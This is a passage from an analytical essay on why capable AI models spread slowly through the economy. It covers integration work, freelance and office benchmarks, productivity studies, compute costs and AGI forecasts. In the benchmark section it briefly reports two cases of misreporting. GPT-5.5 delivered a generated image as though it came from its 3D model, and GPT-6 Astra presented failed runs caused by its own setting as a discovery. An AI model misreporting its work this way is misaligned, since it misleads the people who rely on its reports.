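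A high score also doesn't prove that a system is general. ARC Prize runs a separate competition for systems that entrants build for the purpose and that work without an internet connection. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The competition has its own rules, so the small difference from GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% means little, but the result does show that a system built for unfamiliar games can do well at them. Developers of general models can practise on the public games too, which may explain some of the rise since March.

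ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Every game has fixed rules and a definite end. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, whereas insurers don't always respond the same way to the same request.

### Learning on the job

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* counts carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next as "continual learning". People carry lessons forward at work for years. A new billing clerk learns which insurer rejects claims for trivial reasons, which doctors write unreliable notes and who to call when the website fails. Most AI models can consult notes from earlier sessions, but their underlying abilities stay the same until the next version.

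Suppose an AI always makes mistakes on 5% of claims, while a new clerk starts at 20% and halves that rate every month. The clerk matches the AI after two months and makes a quarter as many mistakes after four. The AI would have scored much better than the clerk on an exam given on the first day. This may be one reason models with excellent test scores can disappoint the people who work with them.

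In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, fails and leaves, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions become, no student will learn to play from them. Written notes work well for facts, such as an insurer's new postal address, but many skills are hard to put into words.

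Amodei has answered that models may not need to learn as people do, because they already know so much and can read so much at once. A model that can take in a million tokens can read roughly 750,000 words before it starts work, which would take a person 50 hours at 250 words a minute. At a hospital with good written records, reading them might replace most of a clerk's training. It would help less where the rules are unwritten and only two people know them.

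Developers could instead retrain a separate copy of the model for each customer. Retraining could teach the copy skills that nobody can write down, but it can also damage old abilities. The hospital would also need a way to score the work and permission to use patients' records.

Sutton thinks the problem is more fundamental. Sutton's 2019 essay ended by calling for "AI agents that can discover like we can", instead of agents that contain what people have discovered. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models mostly imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions, so another kind of system would eventually overtake them. The proofs of 2026 make it hard to maintain that language models can only imitate. But the agents that found them were searching for answers that a computer could check within seconds, whereas a clerk may wait weeks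 to find out whether an appeal worked.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that at least part of the problem is easy to fix, since better memory alone added more than 30 points. But a game lasts hundreds or thousands of moves, while a job can last decades. A more convincing test would put an agent in an office for three months, without updates from its developer, and compare its work in the first and last weeks.

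Patel expects developers to solve the problem eventually and thinks the consequences could be dramatic. A clerk who learns a trick for dealing with one insurer may teach it to a few colleagues, but copies of an AI could combine what they had all learned in thousands of workplaces. The model might then become competent at nearly every job without another research breakthrough. That would reverse the order in the God-in-a-box assumption, because people would have to put the AI to work before it became fully general. Combining the lessons would also depend on whether hospitals let the AI use what it learned from their records at other hospitals.

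## What it takes to put a general model to work, and whether it can be done everywhere at once

An AI can learn a hospital's unwritten rules only after someone gives it access to the hospital's systems. Granting that access is one part of integration work. Following a single job is the easiest way to see how much the other parts involve.

Evans, in *AI, tools and transformation*, uses the example of accounts payable, the work of paying a firm's suppliers. The hospital might receive 200,000 invoices a year, for everything from gloves to lift repairs. A clerk matches each invoice to an order and a delivery record, gets a manager's approval and sends the payment. None of this is intellectually hard for a model that can help solve long-standing problems in mathematics. But Evans points out that a process like this may involve 50 or 500 people across five departments, three official record-keeping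 systems and four sets of regulations. An employee with a good idea for changing the process can't change how everybody else works.

| Step | What an abler AI could do itself | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Operate the purchasing and payment software, or write code to connect the two | Grant the logins and decide what the AI may see and change |
| Unwritten rules | Infer rules from old invoices and emails, and ask clerks about exceptions | Answer, and settle cases where departments disagree |
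| Error checking | Check its own work and flag doubtful invoices | Decide how many wrong payments to tolerate, and check a sample independently |
| Liability | Draft the contract and record the reason for every payment | Sign the contract and bear the losses |
| Changed routines | Design a new process and teach it to the staff | Agree to it, along with the suppliers |

AI has recently taken over much of the technical work in the first row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model can fill in online forms and update customer records by operating ordinary software through the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by AI engineers who had early access, found that the model could deploy and debug entire systems in one attempt. The weakness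 in using a screen that METR measured in 2025 has therefore shrunk, but the model still fails more than a quarter of routine computer tasks, which would be too many for a clerk.

Models have trouble finding out how a firm really works. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models had to complete long office projects using thousands of scattered messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The weaker models overlooked files, while the stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. In accounts payable, such a detail might be a discount that a supplier agreed to by email but that the contract doesn't mention. If nobody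 had written a rule down, the AI would also have to detect that information was missing and ask for it.

The amount of checking needed depends on how well the AI can identify its own likely mistakes. If it handled 98% of the invoices correctly, it would get 4,000 wrong each year. Spending three minutes checking every invoice would take clerks 10,000 hours, the working year of five or six people. If the AI could pick out a doubtful 10% that contained nine tenths of its mistakes, checking those would take 1,000 hours and 400 wrong payments would slip through. Whether 400 is acceptable depends on the amounts and on how many mistakes the clerks made before, which the hospital may never have measured.

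Better AI helps least with liability. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with new bank details, and the AI pays out $80,000. The hospital and the software company have to agree in advance who would bear the loss. The software company might accept the risk only if a person approves large payments, which would put a clerk back into the process. A more capable AI would pay fewer fraudulent invoices, making the risk cheaper to insure, but a person or organization would still have to cover any losses.

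Then the hospital has to change its routines. Evans reckons that the sales process alone takes 18 months. If the hospital then needed three months to connect the AI, two to collect the rules and three for a trial, the whole project would take 26 months. An AI that could connect itself and collect the rules in an afternoon would cut that to about 21. To shorten the project much further, the hospital would have to make decisions faster, which it might well do if its managers saw a rival saving money.

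### Pilots and visiting engineers

Large companies usually change such processes by running pilots, and Evans says that roughly half of these work. A firm with 300 processes that ran ten pilots a year, half of them successful, would need 60 years to change them all. A general AI could shorten this time, because once the hospital had done the contract and the security review for accounts payable, it could reuse much of that work for payroll, and then for ordering supplies.

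Firms have tried the cheaper shortcut of giving every employee a chatbot. Evans observes that a small number use it a lot, a larger group uses it a couple of times a week, and many hardly use it at all. He thinks this is mainly because people find it hard to see what a tool could do for their own work. A good divorce lawyer, for example, spends the day thinking about clients rather than legal software. An AI that could find these uses by itself would remove this obstacle, but it would first need permission to watch people work.

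For now, AI companies send "forward-deployed engineers" to work inside a customer's business, where they look for tasks worth automating and build the software to do it. Evans reports that the big AI laboratories now have their own "deploycos", or deployment companies, for this purpose. This is strong evidence that the models aren't ready to use without such help, because the companies have every reason to sell a product that doesn't need it. *AI 2027* predicted something similar, a boom for consultants who help businesses integrate AI. But the engineers' visits may get shorter, because those who have connected an AI to one hospital's payment software can reuse most of their work at the next hospital with the same software, and the AI can do more of the programming each year.

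### Jobs that need almost no set-up

A client who hires a freelancer online to animate an advertisement has already written a brief and attached the files. The freelancer doesn't need a login or have to change anyone's routine. An AI that could do such jobs would be useful from its first day, so they are a good way to test whether an AI can do the work, separately from whether a workplace is ready to use it.

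Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and 3D design. It excludes projects that require physical labour or direct contact with the client. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

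When the index came out, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out.

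This is rapid progress, but Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects, and a lack of integration work can't explain those failures. So firms may be automating slowly partly because AI isn't yet good enough at the work itself. The failure rate may exaggerate the problem for a hospital, since some of the projects required skills, such as animation, that aren't needed to pay invoices.

Cost is another obstacle. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, and 15.8% of its results were acceptable, each acceptable result would cost about $950. The freelancers charged an average of $633. Most projects finished within the budget, so the true cost was lower, but a client would also have to spend time checking which results were acceptable.

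Checking an AI's work can be difficult. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of from the crude 3D model it also delivered. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save on human reviewers, and the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%. To catch the fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work that is hard for agents. A hospital couldn't simply hand its error checking to a second AI with the same weaknesses.

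Epoch AI ran a similar test on tasks its own staff do regularly (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the first results, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. The work on every task would still have needed to be rejected or revised. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing.

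Epoch AI had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. A model that scores 65% may save a firm almost nothing, while a modestly better one may save a great deal because people can stop redoing the work. So forecasters have a reason not to conclude too much from years of small effects.

### A company that set out to double its output

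AI is easier to integrate into software development than into most other work, because developers already work on a computer and can often test their work automatically. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they got accepted each month, using as much AI as they liked. He, Agarwal and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case.

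It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer had made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025, and made 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started to use it, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after starting, while the colleagues go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is

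$$\frac{28/20}{22/20} \approx 1.27$$

or a 27% increase. By this method, the main estimate was that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. The developers chose for themselves when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The gain took time even though the tools worked from the first day. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer started to use AI, and most of the rest of the gain came as they used it more. In one version of the analysis, AI multiplied output by an estimated 1.51 after three months and 1.99 after nine. Better models came out during the same period, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of those models from the effect of practice. If practice was the main cause, then even a tool that is very easy to install takes most of a year to deliver its full benefit.

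AI also helped far more with new code than with old. Output rose by about 44% in code collections the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. A hospital with 20-year-old payment software would probably see a gain closer to 12%.

Reviewing became the bottleneck as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company moved much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also approved more changes without comment, yet developers didn't later reverse a larger share of them. This is encouraging for automating error checking, though reversals don't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet.

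### From code to finished software

Doubling the number of code changes doesn't double the amount of useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

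| What developers produced | Amount after adopting AI, if the amount before is 1 |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage that depends more on people. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In the weak-link formula that gave Ramani and Wang's result, this corresponds to $\rho = 1 - 1/0.25 = -3$. If there were only two equally important stages, even unlimited output at the first would raise the total by a factor of only

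$$\left(\frac{0 + 1}{2}\right)^{-1/3} = 2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$$

This is close to the observed 1.3 for releases. The match may be partly luck, since software has more than two stages, but it suggests that weak links are a constraint in practice as well as in theory.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers launched more apps overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them yet. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, so they wouldn't include a better invoice system that a hospital built with AI.

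### Waymo's expansion

Waymo's robotaxis show how much integration work a developer may have to repeat in each new place. Although the same software drives the cars everywhere, Waymo has opened its driverless service one city at a time. It opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, San Francisco in June 2024, Los Angeles in November 2024, Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025.

Before Waymo carries passengers in a new city, it maps the streets and tests its cars with trained people behind the wheel. It also needs places to charge, clean and repair the cars, and in some places it needs permission. California's regulator did not let Waymo sell driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco until August 2023, and city officials objected. Two years later, New York City let the company test a few cars, but only with a person in the driver's seat.

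The first two openings were 44 months apart, and the next three followed after five, four and three months. So the work needed for each new city seems to have fallen steeply, although it hasn't disappeared. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book through Uber, which also arranges for the cars to be looked after, so part of the reduction came from handing work to another company.

An AI for accounts payable could follow the same pattern. The first hospital might take two years and the hundredth a few weeks, since processing invoices doesn't require depots or street maps. A forecast based on the first few installations would then be much too pessimistic, but it would still be wrong to assume that every hospital could start on the same day.

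### Wide use and small effects

Surveys of whole economies mostly show firms using AI without much effect. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarises answers that central banks and a university collected from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Some 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average productivity gain was 0.29%.

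This is partly because executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they got done in that time, the gain would be less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They expected productivity to rise by another 1.4% over the next three years, which is about five times the effect so far but far short of a transformation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) also tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy. As of May 2026, seven of them showed no evidence of it.

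Yet people have adopted AI extremely fast. OpenAI reports more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Very few companies have grown twelvefold in a year from such a large base. Most of that growth came after the executives answered the survey, so it may already understate the effects.

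Both sets of figures can be right, because a chatbot's users do their own integration work. Someone improving a letter pastes it in, reads the result and takes responsibility for sending it. This takes seconds and needs nobody else's agreement. But people still need time to discover what AI can do for them. OpenAI found that six months after opening an account, individual users sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and tried twice as many different tasks.

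The readiness claim is therefore close to true for work that one person can hand over and check, and false for work that involves a whole organisation, such as accounts payable. Coding is in between, because one developer can start using an agent in a morning, but a company has to reorganise how it reviews code to benefit.

### What a million heavy users would cost

Even if every firm had finished its integration work, they could all use AI at once only if there were enough computing power and they could afford it. A billion people already use chatbots, so light use by many people at once isn't a problem. Processing the hospital's invoices would be cheap too. At 50 cents each, they would cost $100,000 a year. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so if all of them had as many invoices, the total would be $600 million a year.

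Harder work costs far more. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, as OpenAI reported in its account of what its agents could do. Over 250 working days, that comes to

$$\$2{,}400 \times 250 = \$600{,}000$$

A million people who used AI as intensively would therefore need $600 billion worth a year, which is a thousand times the cost of the hospitals' invoices and nearly nine times what Anthropic would sell in a year at its third-quarter rate. For 100 million office workers, the bill would be $60 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual output. These are list prices, and OpenAI pays less to run its own models, but the figures give some idea of how much more capacity the industry would need if everyone worked as OpenAI's researchers do.

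Prices are falling very quickly, however. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average the cost fell 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to the researchers' work, the bill would shrink like this:

| People using AI as intensively as OpenAI's median researcher | Yearly cost at October 2026 prices | After one year | After two years |
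|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $600 billion | $46 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 100 million | $60 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $355 billion |

On these assumptions, a shortage of computing power would delay universal use by two or three years instead of preventing it. That delay would matter a lot for forecasts that everything will change within months of an invention, but much less for forecasts about the 2030s.

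The rate of 13 may be too high for this purpose. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish report on the same research, says the fall in cost slowed from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later. At 32% a quarter, costs drop 4.7-fold a year ($0.68^4$ is about 0.21), so the bill for a million people would still be $128 billion after one year and $27 billion after two. The benchmarks consist of exam questions and games, and nobody knows whether the cost of a week's research falls as fast. On some tests, the cost barely changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

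### Why cheaper AI may not be enough

The estimates also assume that people will keep using the same amount of AI at the same standard, but OpenAI's researchers have not. The median researcher used just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), so use quadrupled in about two months. It rose 62% from September to October alone. More and more researchers were also running four or more agents at once. This growth can't last long, because another year at the September-to-October rate would multiply the bill more than 300-fold, but for now demand is growing much faster than prices are falling.

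Lower prices create some of this demand. Suppose it costs $1 to have an AI investigate an invoice for fraud, and the hospital spends $4,000 a year investigating only its 4,000 largest invoices. If the price drops 13-fold to about 8 cents, the hospital might decide to investigate all 200,000. It would then use 50 times as much AI and spend about $15,400 a year.

Customers also tend to want the newest model, which may cost more than the last. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks the new model used so few tokens that the cost was about the same, but on a broader set of tests it cost more for a similar score. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat GPT-6 Astra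 on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

Some companies have already limited how much their employees use AI. Uber encouraged its staff to use as much AI as possible and spent its AI budget for the year in four months, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. It then had to cap what each person could spend. Accenture, a consulting firm, told employees to stop using AI for basic tasks such as turning documents into slides. Both companies had a general-purpose model and could connect it to their systems, but they restricted its use because the results weren't worth the money.

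When computing power is scarce, the highest bidder gets it first, and AI companies may outbid everyone else. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. A hospital is unlikely to value its invoice software that highly. If AI research becomes more productive as models improve, laboratories will have even more reason to keep the chips for themselves, and customers with the smallest budgets will wait longest for access.

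AI can also help relieve the shortage. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol improved the software that delivers its models to users and cut the cost of doing so by 20%. The company has also designed a chip that, in tests, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per unit of electricity as the commercial systems it was compared with. But companies still have to manufacture the chips and build the data centres. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, which suggests that even a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue can't get all the capacity it wants at a good price.

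### Permission to use the best models

Even a hospital with the money, the chips and a finished installation needs permission to use the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The government lifted its restrictions on one of them, Fable 5, on 30 June, and users worldwide got it back the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

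The withdrawal interrupted the Remote Labor Index, whose testers had finished only 218 of the 240 projects when they lost access to Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A research group can wait three weeks to finish a test, but a hospital is expected to pay its suppliers on time. A hospital that relied on one model would need a second model ready, or clerks who still remembered how to do the work. Preparing a backup adds to the integration work, and it matters more with a more capable AI, because the hospital would lose more if the model were withdrawn.

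When thousands of firms depend on the same model, one official can cut off their access to it on the same afternoon, which no government could have done with the electric motor.

Companies also release models in stages. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. In September, it launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised paying users access over the following days. A delay of days hardly affects a forecast, but a longer one could give the first users a large advantage, particularly in finding security flaws before others can fix them.

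Some models may never reach the public. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal. The hospital could manage its invoices without such a model. A drug company looking for a new molecule might need one, and could wait years for a system that another company's employees already use every day.

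## How the assumption changes forecasts of AI's arrival, growth and risk

Without the God-in-a-box assumption, an AI company's staff might be able to use a model years before a drug company can, and forecasters would have to decide which date counts as AI's arrival. Two forecasters could then agree about everything that will happen and still give dates decades apart.

### The laboratory and the field

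Steve Newman argues in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (2023) that AGI will have no single moment of arrival, unlike the nuclear age, which began with the first test explosion in New Mexico at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945. AGI might first exist as a single system that occupies a data centre, and only much later as a thousand affordable workers that a factory can order by phone. Newman lists ten attributes that could improve at different speeds, including cost, reliability, the number of copies available, the ability to work unsupervised and the quality of robot bodies.

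Which attributes of AI matter depends on what the forecast is for. A few copies of an expert-level AI in one laboratory might be enough to design a biological weapon. Speeding up AI research might take thousands or millions of copies but no robot bodies. Changing the whole economy would take many millions of copies, probably with robot bodies.

Newman estimated that the cost of running a given AI would fall about tenfold every two years, so an AI that cost $1,000 an hour at first would take six years to reach $1. Costs have since fallen faster. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, and cites prices that have fallen 13-fold a year. The same drop to $1 would take about five years at the first rate and a little under three at the second. Cost should therefore delay an AI's move from the laboratory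 to the field by less time than Newman estimated.

In March 2024 Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped to define universal intelligence, put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50-50 but thought practical deployment was "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with 50% for minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November his estimate was provisionally 65% before 2028,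 according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) was forecasting a different event, although its answers seem to put AGI more than 20 years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports those answers, which the panel gave in April and May 2026.

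| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | An AI agent can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, full AGI | An AI covers the whole range of human cognition | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Panel's experts | A commercial AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 |
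| Panel's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

Different definitions could explain some of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's, but not all of it. An AI could match a typical billing clerk in 2027 and still be worse than the best actuaries, or too expensive to replace them, in 2045, which would fit both forecasts. But Legg's full AGI requires at least as much ability as the panel's version, and it should follow by about 2034 if minimal AGI arrives by 2028. The panel puts only a 25% chance on its version arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. Some of the difference may come from the panel's conditions about price and commercial release, but Legg and the panel probably also disagree about how quickly AI will go from average to excellent.

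The median expert on the panel saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. But the panel may have been too cautious. Its experts expected the longest software task that AI can complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured one model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

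On average, the same experts gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, ten years before their median date for AGI. A hospital that used their AGI forecast to decide when to prepare for AI would therefore start much too late.

### Davidson's model of a takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model that replaces the arrival date with a period. The period begins when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it can do 100%. The model's main quantity is effective compute, which measures how much useful training a developer can buy:

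$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{computing power per dollar} \times \text{efficiency of algorithms}$$

As effective compute in the largest training run grows, AI can do more tasks. These variables determine how fast that happens:

- **The training requirement** is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task.
- **The gap** is how many times more effective compute an AI needs to do 100% of tasks than to do 20%.
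- **Investment** is how quickly companies increase their spending on chips and training.
- **Returns to research** are how much chips and algorithms improve when more research goes into them.
- **Running costs** determine how many copies people can put to work once they have trained the AI.
- **Substitution** is how easily plentiful work on automated tasks makes up for the tasks that only people can do.

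The variables feed back into one another. An AI that can do 30% of tasks can take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next AI better. The first AI's profits also encourage investors to spend more.

Davidson's central guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, crossing the gap would take four years. If AI's help with research raised growth to 100-fold a year after the first two years, the rest would take one year instead of two, making three in total. Davidson's full model is much more complicated but gave a similar result, with roughly even odds that the period would last less than three years.

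The God-in-a-box assumption implies almost no gap, because the first AI that can do a fifth of the work can also do nearly all of it. Without feedback, the period would last one year with a gap of 10 and eight years with a gap of 100 million. Evidence that abilities rise together suggests a smaller gap and therefore a shorter period, while evidence of jaggedness suggests a larger gap and a longer period.

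The model is less informative about readiness. Davidson counted a task as one AI could readily do if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year of deciding to. Paying suppliers wouldn't meet that standard at a hospital that needs 26 months to change how it pays them, even if an AI could do all the work. So the end of Davidson's period is closer to Newman's laboratory date than to the date in the field.

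### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set out to forecast the date in the field. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They asked whether AI and robots would be doing most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They divided the question into ten steps, estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied:

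| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Cut the cost of an hour of human-equivalent work below $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively increase the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
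| Avoid delays caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| Avoid derailment by a pandemic | 90% | 0.4% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The first row shows how much the assumption can change a forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought people would probably invent the algorithms by 2043. A forecaster who accepted that estimate and believed that everything else follows quickly from the invention could conclude that transformative AI was more likely than not by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also included nine other steps, which together reduce the probability by a factor of 150.

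Multiplying so many probabilities almost automatically produces a small result. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this, but say the method is fair as long as forecasters account for other routes to the same result and estimate each step's chance assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

That adjustment can be enormous. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is generally fast, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and a 70% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 40% chance. Any single step then has a 55% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives about 0.25%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is

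$$0.3 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.7 \times 0.4^{10} \approx 10.5\%$$

which is about 40 times higher. Each success is evidence that progress is fast, so the chance of the second step rises to 65% after the first succeeds, and the later steps approach 90%. A forecaster who forgot to keep raising the estimates would be wrong by a factor of 40 without making a bad guess about any single step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make adjustments of this kind. For example, they gave chip production a much better chance than they would have if AI were not already succeeding. They also lowered the chances of some later steps, because they expected governments to fear AGI and perhaps fight over it. Nobody can check whether these adjustments were large enough, but some of the steps are closely connected. If AGI needs little computing power, it will be cheap to run and the world won't need many more chips, so those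 two steps, which were given chances of 16% and 46%, would probably succeed together.

### How the estimates have aged

The 60% for algorithms now looks too low. Since 2023, general-purpose models have helped to prove new mathematical results, and one has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. The 40% for fast learning is harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would need new ways to practise in simulation or in parallel, and developers have since built training environments that provide both, but a model still can't learn a job from experience the way a new clerk does.

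The cost estimate has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their guide to how much computing AGI would need. They estimated that existing chips were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most in 15 years, or about 1.4-fold a year. They may still be right about the chips, but better algorithms and cheaper ways of delivering models have cut the cost of a given result far faster than that. Claude Fable 5's maximum budget on the Remote Labor Index comes to about $13 for each hour that a freelancer needed for the median project. That is already below $25 an hour, but the model failed at most of the jobs.

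Even with these estimates corrected, the final probability stays low. Raising the first three steps to 95%, 70% and 80% gives 5.5%. Treating all three as certain gives about 10%, because the forecast also depends on seven other steps, which include robots, chips, power and politics. Optimists about software therefore can't dismiss the forecast just by pointing to better models. They can reasonably reply that few of them are predicting the outcome it estimates, since many of the effects they expect, good and bad, don't need robots in every workplace.

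### When the first job is AI research

A forecaster could accept that every hospital will need years of integration work and still expect a sudden transformation. AI companies have already done that work in their own laboratories. If AI can speed up AI research, using it there might produce systems that make every later deployment much easier, as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

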